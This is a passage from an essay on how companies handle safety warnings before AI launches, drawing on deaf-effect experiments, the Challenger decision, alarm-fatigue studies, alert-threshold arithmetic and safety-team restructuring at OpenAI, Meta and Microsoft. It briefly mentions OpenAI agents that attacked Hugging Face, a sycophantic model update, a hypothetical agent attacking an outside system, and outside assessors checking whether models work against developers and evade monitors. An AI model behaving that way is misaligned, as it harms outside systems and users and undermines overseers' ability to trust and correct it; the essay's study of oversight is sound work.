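A later experiment is closer to the chatbot launch. Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, asked 105 undergraduates to act as a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems while management was pressing for the system to go live. They had to choose between launching it and holding it for more testing. The experiment varied the reporter's credibility and whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job. Participants found the warning more relevant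 when the reporter was credible or had that role, and also when they believed the project was risky. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, likewise found that people ignore bad news from someone who lacks credibility or has no official role in reporting it. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, found that managers are also more likely to ignore bad news when they overestimate their control over the project or believe the workplace is highly political. The second belief presumably makes it easier to attribute a warning to someone's private agenda.

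How people respond to a warning also depends on their relationship with the messenger. In two experiments, Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), in *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, found that participants took a warning more seriously, and were less willing to continue the project it concerned, if they regarded the messenger as a partner. This effect was larger among participants who felt firmly in control and smaller when the scenario described the possible outcomes as losses.

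Support from top management seems to help an unpopular messenger, within limits. In *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors*, accounting students played a senior vice president whose pensions website could earn the company 60 million euros if it reached the market first. An auditor advised changing course. Some students read that the auditor was a trusted partner, and others that he was an opponent who liked to embarrass project owners. The experiment also varied whether the executive board personally followed up on auditors' recommendations or ignored them.

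Among the 78 usable answers, the board's support had no effect on average on whether students heeded the auditor. It made them more likely to heed an auditor they saw as an opponent, but seemed to make them less likely to heed one they saw as a partner, perhaps because the threat of the board made the auditor seem less on their side. The finding about partners needs replicating before anybody relies on it. It comes from a small sample of students with about three months' work experience on average, and the interaction between support and relationship explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in their decisions, compared with about 16 per cent for the relationship itself.

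In all these experiments, participants were free to ignore the warning, and even the auditor who had the board's support could only make recommendations. The results therefore apply to advisory alerts, and they predict that the same fault will get a different response depending on who reports it. A binding alert removes that dependence at the moment of decision, because the launch has to wait whatever the product lead thinks of the tester. An easier measure is to send every alert in the name of the central safety function, including those first raised by a junior engineer, so that each one comes from somebody whose job is to report problems.

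The sycophantic GPT-4o update is a useful test because its testers had the kind of official role that the experiments support, and OpenAI launched it anyway. The testers lacked a definite claim, which fits the step in Cuellar's account where a warning must seem relevant before it changes anything. The case also fits a survey in which auditors said that executives sometimes played down or ignored even their reports.

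Deafness describes the Meta companions case less well, since Mark Zuckerberg seems to have heard the argument and rejected it. A more credible messenger might not have changed the outcome, so the only rule that could have helped is one that let someone else decide.

### How danger becomes normal

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the seals. They wanted to wait until the seals were at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 degrees Celsius), the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. NASA managers disputed the evidence. Thiokol's managers conferred in private, withdrew the advice, and approved the launch. A joint failed, and the shuttle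 broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan (1996), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, found that the decisive steps towards the space shuttle disaster were taken over several years. The boosters' designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings that sealed the joints. When recovered boosters showed damage, engineers studied it, found reasons to think the joint would still hold, and formally accepted the risk. They then judged the next damage against what they had already accepted instead of the original design. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Drawing on official records and interviews with people involved, she rejects the usual explanation that managers under schedule pressure knowingly risked the crew's lives. On her account, the people involved were mostly following NASA's procedures, which suggests that procedures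 alone may not prevent such failures.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA had something resembling a binding alert. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that NASA placed a formal constraint on further launches in July 1985, after serious seal damage. The manager of the booster project then waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last, which was in effect a product lead exempting their own product from the alert.

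Vaughan's other main idea is structural secrecy, the way an organisation's division of work keeps information from people who need it even when nobody is hiding anything. The top officials who approved the launch didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. The argument had taken place at a lower level, and the people there treated the matter as closed once Thiokol changed its advice.

If normalisation is occurring, the severity rating of a recurring fault should drift downwards even though no new evidence shows the fault is safe. A company could check its own records for this pattern. The remedy is to compare each recurrence with the original standard and to give every exception an expiry date, after which someone outside the team must decide whether to renew it. The remedy for structural secrecy is to send every objection to the final decision-maker, even if her subordinates believe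 they have resolved it.

Vaughan's ideas of normalisation of deviance and structural secrecy both partly fit OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Staff may have found the early signs ordinary, but Vaughan describes people who repeatedly analysed a fault and signed documents accepting it, and OpenAI's account includes no such series of decisions. Structural secrecy fits better, because the people leading the response in early July did not have information that other teams had already seen.

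Vaughan studied one organisation, after its disaster had happened. Her book can show how engineers came to accept a danger, but it can't show the number of other organisations that accept similar anomalies for years and are right to do so.

### Staff whose only power is persuasion

Technology companies employ people to make their AI products fairer or less harmful, but often give them no authority over the teams that build those products. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who did this work in industry. Interviewees commonly described companies that acted only after outside pressure, such as bad press. Preventing harm counted for little in the usual measures of success, and it was often unclear who was responsible for the work. xAI's handling of Grok's sexual images follows this pattern.

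Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers who promote AI ethics in their companies and found three main obstacles. Companies organised work around product launches, so ethical concerns that threatened a launch date were unwelcome. Companies also rewarded what they could measure, and ethical problems are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships these workers relied on to get things done. Because the workers depended on goodwill, raising a problem was personally risky, and the researchers found that the risk was greater for people from marginalised backgrounds.

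Because companies move product leads between jobs, an alert should be addressed to a post, with a register showing who holds it today. When a lead moves, a tester with a binding alert then needs only the successor's name, instead of having to start again after a year spent winning the old lead's trust. The natural remedy for the measurement problem is to let staff hold up a launch on the basis of their judgement, as OpenAI promised after the sycophantic update, provided that a specific person has to honour the promise.

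Both studies rely on accounts from people who may have lost the arguments they describe. A product manager at the same meeting might remember an ethics specialist who raised a vague objection the day before launch and couldn't say what would satisfy it. Interviews with both sides of the same disputes would be more informative. The studies also cover a broad range of harms across the technology industry, so their findings may not fully apply to the teams that test the most powerful models. Those teams' warnings now sometimes come with published thresholds.

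### How bonuses and rivals change the decision

A product lead can disregard a good warning without being careless or dishonest. In an invented example, a week's delay would cost the company $1 million, and launching with the fault would carry a 5 per cent risk of a $40 million incident. The expected loss from launching is $2 million (0.05 × $40 million), so the company should wait.

The lead, by contrast, gets a $30,000 bonus if she launches on time. An incident would cost her $200,000 in pay and prospects, but only if people trace it to her decision, and there is an even chance that they will. With a 5 per cent risk of an incident, her expected loss is 0.05 × 0.5 × $200,000, or $5,000, so she does better by launching. The company should wait whenever the risk is above 2.5 per cent, but she does better by waiting only when it is above 30 per cent. When the risk is between those two figures,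 she will launch even though the company would be better off waiting.

Competition, unlike a launch bonus, changes the company's own calculation. If a rival will take $3 million of business during that week, the cost of the delay rises from $1 million to $4 million, and the company should wait only if the risk is above 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, even executives without a launch bonus will want to launch. Letting one of them decide on exceptions removes the influence of the bonus but not the pressure from competition. The company's calculation also leaves out harm to users that never costs the company anything. A rule inside the company can count that harm only if the company has decided beforehand to give up some profit to prevent it.

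Given these incentives, we would expect executives to be most likely to ignore warnings just before an announced launch. OpenAI's rushed first release of GPT-4o fits that pattern, but the sycophantic update and the costly pause on Astra don't. Incentives may explain why executives are tempted to ignore a warning, but they don't reliably predict what executives did in these cases.

### Warnings that were reasonable to overrule

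A warning looks different to someone who knows what happened next. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told some of them how it had ended. People who were told an outcome judged it more likely than people who weren't, even when they tried to answer as if they didn't know it. Investigators who read old messages after an accident have the same difficulty. The message that described the danger stands out to them, and they never see the hundreds of others the recipient was reading that month.

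Studying only the launches that failed can make executives look more reckless than they were. Suppose a company has 100 launches and testers object to 30 of them. Five launches go badly wrong, including four that testers had objected to. A journalist who investigates the failures will find an ignored warning in 80 per cent of them and may conclude that executives were reckless. But only 4 of the 30 launches that testers objected to, or about 13 per cent, went badly wrong. Overruling some of those objections may have been sensible, particularly where waiting was expensive and the company could quickly reverse any damage.

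The deaf-effect experiments share this weakness. Their scenarios describe projects that really are in trouble, so continuing is always a mistake. Real product leads also hear from auditors and testers who are wrong. An experiment in which half the warnings were mistaken would show whether the messenger's official role and good reputation help people identify the correct warnings, or only make them more likely to obey any warning.

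People can fairly be excused for missing a danger only if they could not have found out about it at the time. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers presented a weak case. They pointed to seal damage on the coldest earlier flight, but managers could answer that seals had also been damaged on a flight at 75 degrees. The engineers' comparison left out the flights without damage. When the Rogers Commission included them, it found damage on all four flights with seals at 63 degrees or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the results. But the temperatures were already on record that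 evening, and adding the undamaged flights to the comparison would have taken much less time than delaying the launch.

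## When should an alert stop work at once?

If it is sometimes reasonable to overrule a warning, a company needs a way to decide which alerts should stop work before anyone has finished checking them. For each alert, the company can require the team to stop immediately, require it to either comply or explain why it won't, or offer non-binding advice.

The basic rule compares two losses. Let p be the probability that the harm will happen if work continues, H the harm that a stop would avert, and C the cost of stopping. Carrying on has an expected loss of p × H, and stopping costs C whether or not the alert was right. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

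p × H > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

The threshold is C/H, which was 2.5 per cent in the earlier example of a $1 million delay and a $40 million incident.

H includes only the harm that a stop can still prevent. If an agent has already copied half the files it is going to copy, stopping it protects only the other half, which halves H and doubles the threshold. C depends on how much the company stops. Suspending one session may cost a few dollars, while halting a training run may cost millions, so it often makes sense to stop something small on weak evidence and wait for better evidence before stopping everything.

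The same comparison works for milder responses. Under comply or explain, the product lead might spend an hour writing her reasons. That is worthwhile even for a fairly unlikely harm, and her answer may show that the danger is greater or smaller than the tester thought. Comply or explain suits dangers that develop slowly enough to leave time for an argument. Advice is enough when the harm is so small or so doubtful that a compulsory reply would not be worth the time.

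### Where the rule breaks down

Often nobody knows the probability. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, it said only that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Staff in that position can instead ask whether the risk is above the threshold. It is easier to judge whether a risk is above 2 per cent than to estimate it, and for many alerts everyone will agree. If they don't, a short pause with a fixed end gives them time to find out.

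The rule also works badly for irreversible harm. A company can restart a training run, but it can't undo a death or recover a stolen model. In an expected-value calculation, a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $100 million, although the larger loss might bankrupt the company. For harms like these, it is safer to set a lower threshold in advance, while nobody is waiting for a launch.

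A company that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too high. Suppose a stop costs $2 million and would avert $100 million of harm, $80 million of which would fall on outsiders. The company should stop at any risk above 2 per cent, but if it counts only its own $20 million, it would carry on until the risk reached 10 per cent. Stops can also hurt outsiders, such as customers whose work depends on the model, and C should include those losses.

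### When almost every alarm is false

In an invented example, a monitor checks 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. It catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. A second review then keeps 90 per cent of the true alarms and 5 per cent of the false ones.

| | Dangerous sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
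| All sessions in a day | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9 | About 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after the second review | 8.1 | About 50 | 14% |

Suppose again that a stop costs $2 million and prevents $100 million of harm, so a stop is justified when the probability of that harm exceeds 2 per cent. After an alert from the monitor alone, the expected loss is about $0.9 million, which justifies a review but not a stop. If the review does not dismiss the alert, the expected loss rises to about $14 million, seven times the cost of stopping.

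In this example, the review leads to about 58 stops a day, which cost $116 million and avert $810 million of harm. The company could therefore pay up to about $690,000 for each of the 1,009 reviews and still have a net benefit, provided that reviewers finished before the harm happened.

No company would accept 58 stops a day at $2 million each, so it makes sense to begin by suspending only the single session. If that costs $1,000 and averts the same harm, the threshold falls to 0.001 per cent, and even an unreviewed alert is far above that. The larger stop can then wait for the review.

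Catching more of the dangerous sessions would hardly improve the alerts. If a monitor caught all ten, only 1 per cent of its alerts would still be correct, compared with about 8 per cent for a monitor that wrongly flagged 0.01 per cent of harmless sessions. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) found that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor for software that looks for intruders on computer networks.

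The second review has to add something new, because a reviewer who reads the same transcript in the same way as the monitor will repeat most of the monitor's mistakes. The review also discards about one real alarm a day, in addition to the one the monitor missed.

### What false alarms do to people

If each alert took 15 minutes to review, 1,009 alerts a day would occupy 32 people for an eight-hour shift, and nearly everything they reviewed would be harmless. Reviewers in that position may respond more slowly or stop responding. Researchers call this alert fatigue or alarm fatigue, and much of the evidence for it comes from hospitals.

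Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8 per cent of them false. Even among 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93 per cent were for episodes too short to warrant treatment.

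Needless alarms seem to slow people down. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1 per cent in intensive care and 99 per cent on the ordinary ward required no action. The more needless alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. Fatigue could explain this, but so could workload or the severity of the patient's illness, and the sample was too small to separate them.

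A later video study suggests that nurses were also judging which alarms mattered. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses responded in 1.2 minutes when the alarm signalled a lethal heart rhythm and in 10.4 minutes otherwise. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia gives an average response time of seven minutes, but less than one minute for alarms that required action. These quick responses are reassuring, but so few alarms require action that the under-one-minute average probably comes from a small number of cases.

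Severity labels may help people judge whether an alert should stop work at once. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found that staff in three Swedish emergency departments confirmed high-severity alarms in a median of 11 seconds and low-severity ones in 132. It took 128 extra alarms an hour to slow the response to high-severity alarms by one second, but only about five to slow the response to low-severity alarms by the same amount.

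Recipients may also be more likely to ignore alerts that repeat earlier ones. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied three and a half years of electronic records from 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder. They were also 10 per cent less likely to accept one for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Acceptance did not vary with the number of patients they saw, and the researchers found no sign that new reminders lost their effect over time. These are correlations, but they suggest that a central safety team should merge duplicate alerts before trying to reduce recipients' workload.

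Security staff face a similar problem, which *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested. Volunteers, recruited mainly through university computing courses and mailing lists, judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false in one group and 86 per cent in the other. Among the 51 people analysed, there was no significant difference between the groups in the share of real attacks they caught. But the median share of escalated alarms that were real was only 33 per cent in the group with more false alarms, compared with 80 per cent in the other, and that group took about 40 per cent longer.

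Most of the fall from 80 to 33 per cent could be due to the higher proportion of false alarms, without any decline in judgement. The group that saw equal numbers of true and false alarms escalated roughly 78 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. At those rates, only about 39 per cent of escalations would have been correct in the other group, which saw 7 true and 43 false alarms. The session also lasted an hour at most, so it can't show how months of false alarms affect an analyst.

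### An illustrative set of severity levels

These results support using a few clearly different alert levels, with very few alerts at the top level. The table is an illustration, and no company is known to use it.

| Level and example | Recipient | Reply due | Default if nobody replies | Who may grant an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop: an agent is attacking an outside system | The person on duty for that model, by phone | Within 15 minutes, with the session already suspended | The whole run shuts down | An executive who does not run the work, for 24 hours at most |
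| Hold: a health chatbot recommends adult doses for toddlers | The product lead | Within one working day, and always before launch | The launch waits | An executive outside the product team, with an expiry date |
| Comply or explain: testers find a new version's tone slightly off | The product lead | Within five working days, or before launch if that is sooner | The alert becomes a hold | The product lead, by giving written reasons |
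| Advice: a tester suggests clearer wording for a help page | The team's ordinary task list | None | Work continues | Nobody needs to |

Several of these arrangements have precedents. OpenAI pages staff about severe alerts and expects them to pause work they can't clear within 30 minutes. Hospitals use exceptions that involve someone other than the clinician. According to *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a "soft stop" in a prescribing system usually lets the clinician continue after acknowledging the warning, while a "hard stop" blocks the order or requires a significant step first, such as consulting a pharmacist.

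The hold resembles a release freeze used by Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, gives a sample policy for a mobile game. If the game's target is to handle 99.9 per cent of requests successfully, and it receives a million requests in four weeks, its error budget is 1,000 failed requests. If the game exceeds this budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and changes that address top-priority problems, until the game meets its target again. The chief technology officer settles disagreements about the calculation or what it requires.

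An error budget, like OpenAI's Critical threshold, defines in advance what counts as serious. An AI developer could, for example, limit the number of unsafe medical answers per million conversations. But because failures are counted only after they happen, an error budget suits small, frequent harms and would be useless against a danger that is catastrophic the first time it occurs.

The deadlines in the table are guesses, and so is the rule that an unanswered comply-or-explain alert becomes a hold. A company that adopted something similar should record how often each kind of alert turns out to be real. If a kind that stops work is real less often than its threshold requires, it should move down a level or go through another review before it stops work. Otherwise the top level will fill with false alarms, and staff will start overriding them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing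 and Patient Outcomes* cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts.

### Could the central team become too cautious?

A central team that can stop work may do so too readily, because it is blamed more for disasters than for delays. One volunteer in the login experiment admitted to escalating many more alarms than seemed clearly justified "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

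A hospital trial shows that excessive caution can endanger people. Researchers randomly assigned clinicians to either standard practice or a nearly hard-stop alert when they prescribed the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can interact dangerously with it. Penn Medicine reports that clinicians backed down after 57.2 per cent of the alerts in the hard-stop group, against 13.5 per cent in the control group. After six months, the university's review board halted the trial because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it, although none came to harm.

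The board could intervene because somebody was recording the delays as well as the dangerous prescriptions. An AI developer that counts only the dangers its central team catches will never learn that the team is too cautious. It should also count the problems caused by stopping work, including those that appear later. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep building features during a release freeze, the changes pile up, and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable when the freeze ends.

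The share of stops that prove mistaken is a poor measure of whether a team is too cautious. In the invented example, about six stops in seven are false alarms, yet each is worth making on the evidence at the time. An executive who saw only that record might take away the team's authority to stop work even though it was saving the company a great deal of money.

### Could product teams stop thinking about safety?

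Aghion and Tirole's theory suggests that product teams may do less checking themselves once somebody else can stop them. A randomised trial in medicine gives some evidence against this, though it doesn't address dangers that nobody has flagged, which are the main worry. In *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, alerts pointed clinicians to signs that a patient's circumstances might be affecting their care. The odds that a clinician would ask about such a sign were 3.6 times as high with an alert, although the margin of error ran from 1.2 to 11.2. Alerts can apparently make people think harder about the problem they are shown.

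Leaving the repair with the product team probably helps. Google's sample policy requires the team that runs a service to investigate any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the four-week error budget, and to give top priority to at least one fix for the root cause.

Alerts should also include their evidence. Earlier research reviewed in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* found that people who can't check whether an alarm is accurate tend to either obey every alarm or ignore them all. If the tester sends the health chatbot's engineers the exact questions that produced an adult dose, they can reproduce the fault and look for other phrasings that cause it.

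A company can find out whether its product teams are leaving safety to others by recording who discovers each fault. If product teams find a smaller share of the faults after alerts become binding, and not just because the central team is finding more, the objection is probably right about that company.

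## Should safety staff sit apart from product teams or inside them?

Where safety staff sit partly determines who finds a fault and how early. The tester in the chatbot example belonged to a central team and found the dangerous dosage two days before launch. If she had worked beside the product engineers, she might have seen the first bad answer weeks earlier, when fixing it would not have delayed the launch. But she would then probably have reported to the product lead.

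### The case for each arrangement

A tester outside the product team can defend an unwelcome finding because the product lead doesn't set her pay or choose her next assignment. She also sees several products, so she may recognise a fault she has already seen in another one. But she depends on engineers to tell her what they are building. If they wait until the model is finished to show her, the launch date is already fixed and any delay is expensive. They may also see her as an opponent if she is a stranger who arrives at the end with objections. In experiments by Nuijten and colleagues, people were less willing to heed a warning from someone they saw as an opponent. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) adds that a central function can become the place where people file warnings instead of acting on them.

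A safety tester embedded in a product team knows what changed in the training data last week and who changed it. She can suggest a repair that the engineers will accept, and most small faults never need a formal alert. But if the team can't fix a fault before launch, she has to tell her own manager that the launch should wait, and if he disagrees, she may have nobody else to tell. She may also have helped to design the safeguard that is failing, which makes her a poor judge of it.

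These arguments assume that people report to whoever they sit with, but a company can have safety specialists work inside product teams and report to a central head, who hires them, sets their pay and decides on promotions. A specialist can then send an alert without the product lead's permission, and somebody outside the team has a reason to back her. This arrangement is weaker if the product lead also writes half of her annual review. Even if the product lead has no part in her review, she may come to share the product team's view of what is normal. The central head can prevent that by moving her to another team every year or two, but each move wastes some of the knowledge that justified embedding her.

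Microsoft adopted something like this after hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of senior American officials in 2023. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The following month, Microsoft announced that it would place deputy chief information security officers in its product groups. By September 2024 they belonged to a council led by the company's chief information security officer, so each deputy could report risks without going through the product group's managers. Microsoft also tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security, which gives them some reason to welcome a deputy's warning. These measures don't amount to stop authority, because a deputy who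 can only report a risk to the council is still giving advice, though to more powerful people.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI moved its safety staff closer to its researchers in July 2026. Mia Glaese, who had led alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and the company's safety teams began reporting to her. In a memo described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety harder to coordinate. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head, reporting to Glaese. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) places the merger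 in a long line of departures and disbanded teams.

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. That team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper said OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

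OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Engadget corrected its story, *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), to say that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer headed the team. According to The Next Web, he had held the post for about five months and now works on the implications of self-improving AI systems. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added OpenAI's denial to its article.

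OpenAI's statement and The Next Web's account both describe a specialist in charge of each kind of risk. The Next Web interprets the change as putting these specialists inside the teams that ship the product. The two accounts may still be compatible if the "existing teams" were safety teams under Jain. The table compares them. Its last three rows are inferences, since neither account describes a procedure for alerts.

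| | Specialists inside product teams | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges a cyber risk | A senior member of the team | The research leader for cybersecurity |
| Whom that person answers to | The head of the team | Saachi Jain |
| Who can issue an alert | Each specialist, to their own manager | Each research leader, or Jain for all of them |
| Who handles a danger that spans biology and cybersecurity | Nobody in particular | Jain |
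| Who hears an unresolved alert next | Whoever manages the head of the team | Glaese |

In the first column, a cyber specialist's alert is advisory unless another rule makes it binding, because the manager who receives it also wants the launch. In the second, Jain can press the case more freely because she does not work for a product lead. But her superior, Glaese, is responsible for research as well as safety. If Jain wants to stop a training run that researchers want to continue, Glaese may settle the matter alone, without anyone above her learning of the disagreement. A rule that sends every such dispute to the Safety Advisory Group in writing would prevent this, although the group only advises the chief executive on launches.

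It has also become harder to tell who speaks for that group. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that the group had been working for two months under Sandhini Agarwal, who was deciding which safeguards were necessary. A former employee told the newsletter that information about safety procedures was so scattered that they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Agarwal left in July 2026, and cites a Wired report of a messy reorganisation among the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models. OpenAI lost Heidecke and Agarwal within weeks of each other and changed the leadership of Preparedness in the same summer that its agents attacked Hugging Face, so an engineer with an urgent alert that August could reasonably have wondered where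 to send it.

Separate teams are also easy to abolish. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI closed the team earlier in 2026 and moved its seven employees elsewhere. OpenAI had previously dissolved teams that worked on controlling superhuman AI and on the company's readiness for general AI. But outsiders notice when a named team disappears, whereas a company might announce nothing if it gradually stopped replacing safety specialists in its product teams.

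OpenAI restricted Astra in August, after the alleged break-up, so it could still restrain a model under whatever arrangement it then had. That counts against the most pessimistic reading of the Financial Times report. It is weaker evidence about which structure works better, because the published threshold probably made Astra an easy case under any structure.

### Assessors who work inside but are employed outside

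On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will assess its safety work from inside the company. These assessors are close to the researchers but don't depend on OpenAI for promotion. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo is sending six people for four months to test, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI's monitors would detect this. They will see unreleased models, training data and behaviour that the monitors have flagged.

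The assessors' access will be limited, however. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

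The terms give Apollo more freedom to publish its findings than to publish what employees tell it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. thezvi welcomed the programme but argued that it fell short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access.

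Embedding safety staff in product teams is largely meant to encourage casual conversation, which a recent dispute may discourage further. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, one of whom had been METR's technical contact in the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told the company's oversight bodies that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and work with outside experts as they had before. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. An employee who isn't sure what she may tell an assessor will probably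 say less. A written list of permitted subjects would help her more than general encouragement to speak up.

### Meta's automated reviews

Meta planned to review products with fewer people, whether inside product teams or apart from them. For years its reviewers had checked new features of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of harmful content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) revealed internal plans to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments. The product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" that identified risks and set out what the team had to do before launch. Meta was considering this even for assessments of risks to young people, violent content and misinformation, according to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk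 assessments*. Current and former employees warned that AI might miss serious risks that people would have caught.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions. The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection checks using AI* adds that people would still handle complex cases and that EU products would keep a separate review process. Rob Sherman, a privacy executive at Meta, confirmed that the company would use the questionnaire and instant decisions, but said in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta" and that humans controlled the process.

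Both descriptions can be accurate if most reviews concern minor changes. People can write the rules and a system can apply them, so that nobody looks at a particular product unless the system refers it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Meta carries out 1,000 reviews a month and automates 900. The same reviewers could then spend ten times as long on each of the other 100, which might well improve safety. But if 1 per cent of the automated reviews concern dangerous products, nobody outside the product team will have examined those nine products each month.

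The questionnaire is the weak point because a team that hasn't thought about parents using its chatbot will answer "no" to a question about children, and an automated reviewer is unlikely to catch the mistake. An embedded specialist might notice it from watching the tests, and an experienced central reviewer might ask who is likely to use the product. Meta could estimate how much the questionnaire misses by having people fully review a random sample of the products the system approved.

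Legal pressure limits how far Meta can go in automating risk assessments. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* notes that an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required the company to conduct privacy reviews since 2012. The new process could be stricter than an advisory review, since the product team has to meet the system's requirements before launch. But that depends on someone outside the team confirming that it has met them.

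### Risk officers at banks

Banks offer better evidence on independence than AI companies do, because many have had risk officers for decades and publish those officers' pay and reporting lines. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied just over 70 of the largest listed bank holding companies in the United States and scored the strength of each one's risk function. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its best-paid people, or earned a salary close to the chief executive's. The score also reflected how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

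Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, banks with a higher score in one year tended to have lower tail risk the next.

Cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid dangerous loans. The risk officer's salary would then be a sign of caution and not its cause. Using the previous year's score makes it less likely that the results reflect banks reacting to losses, and comparing each bank with itself over time removes lasting differences in culture. Neither step accounts for a new chief executive who strengthens risk management and sells the riskiest assets in the same year.

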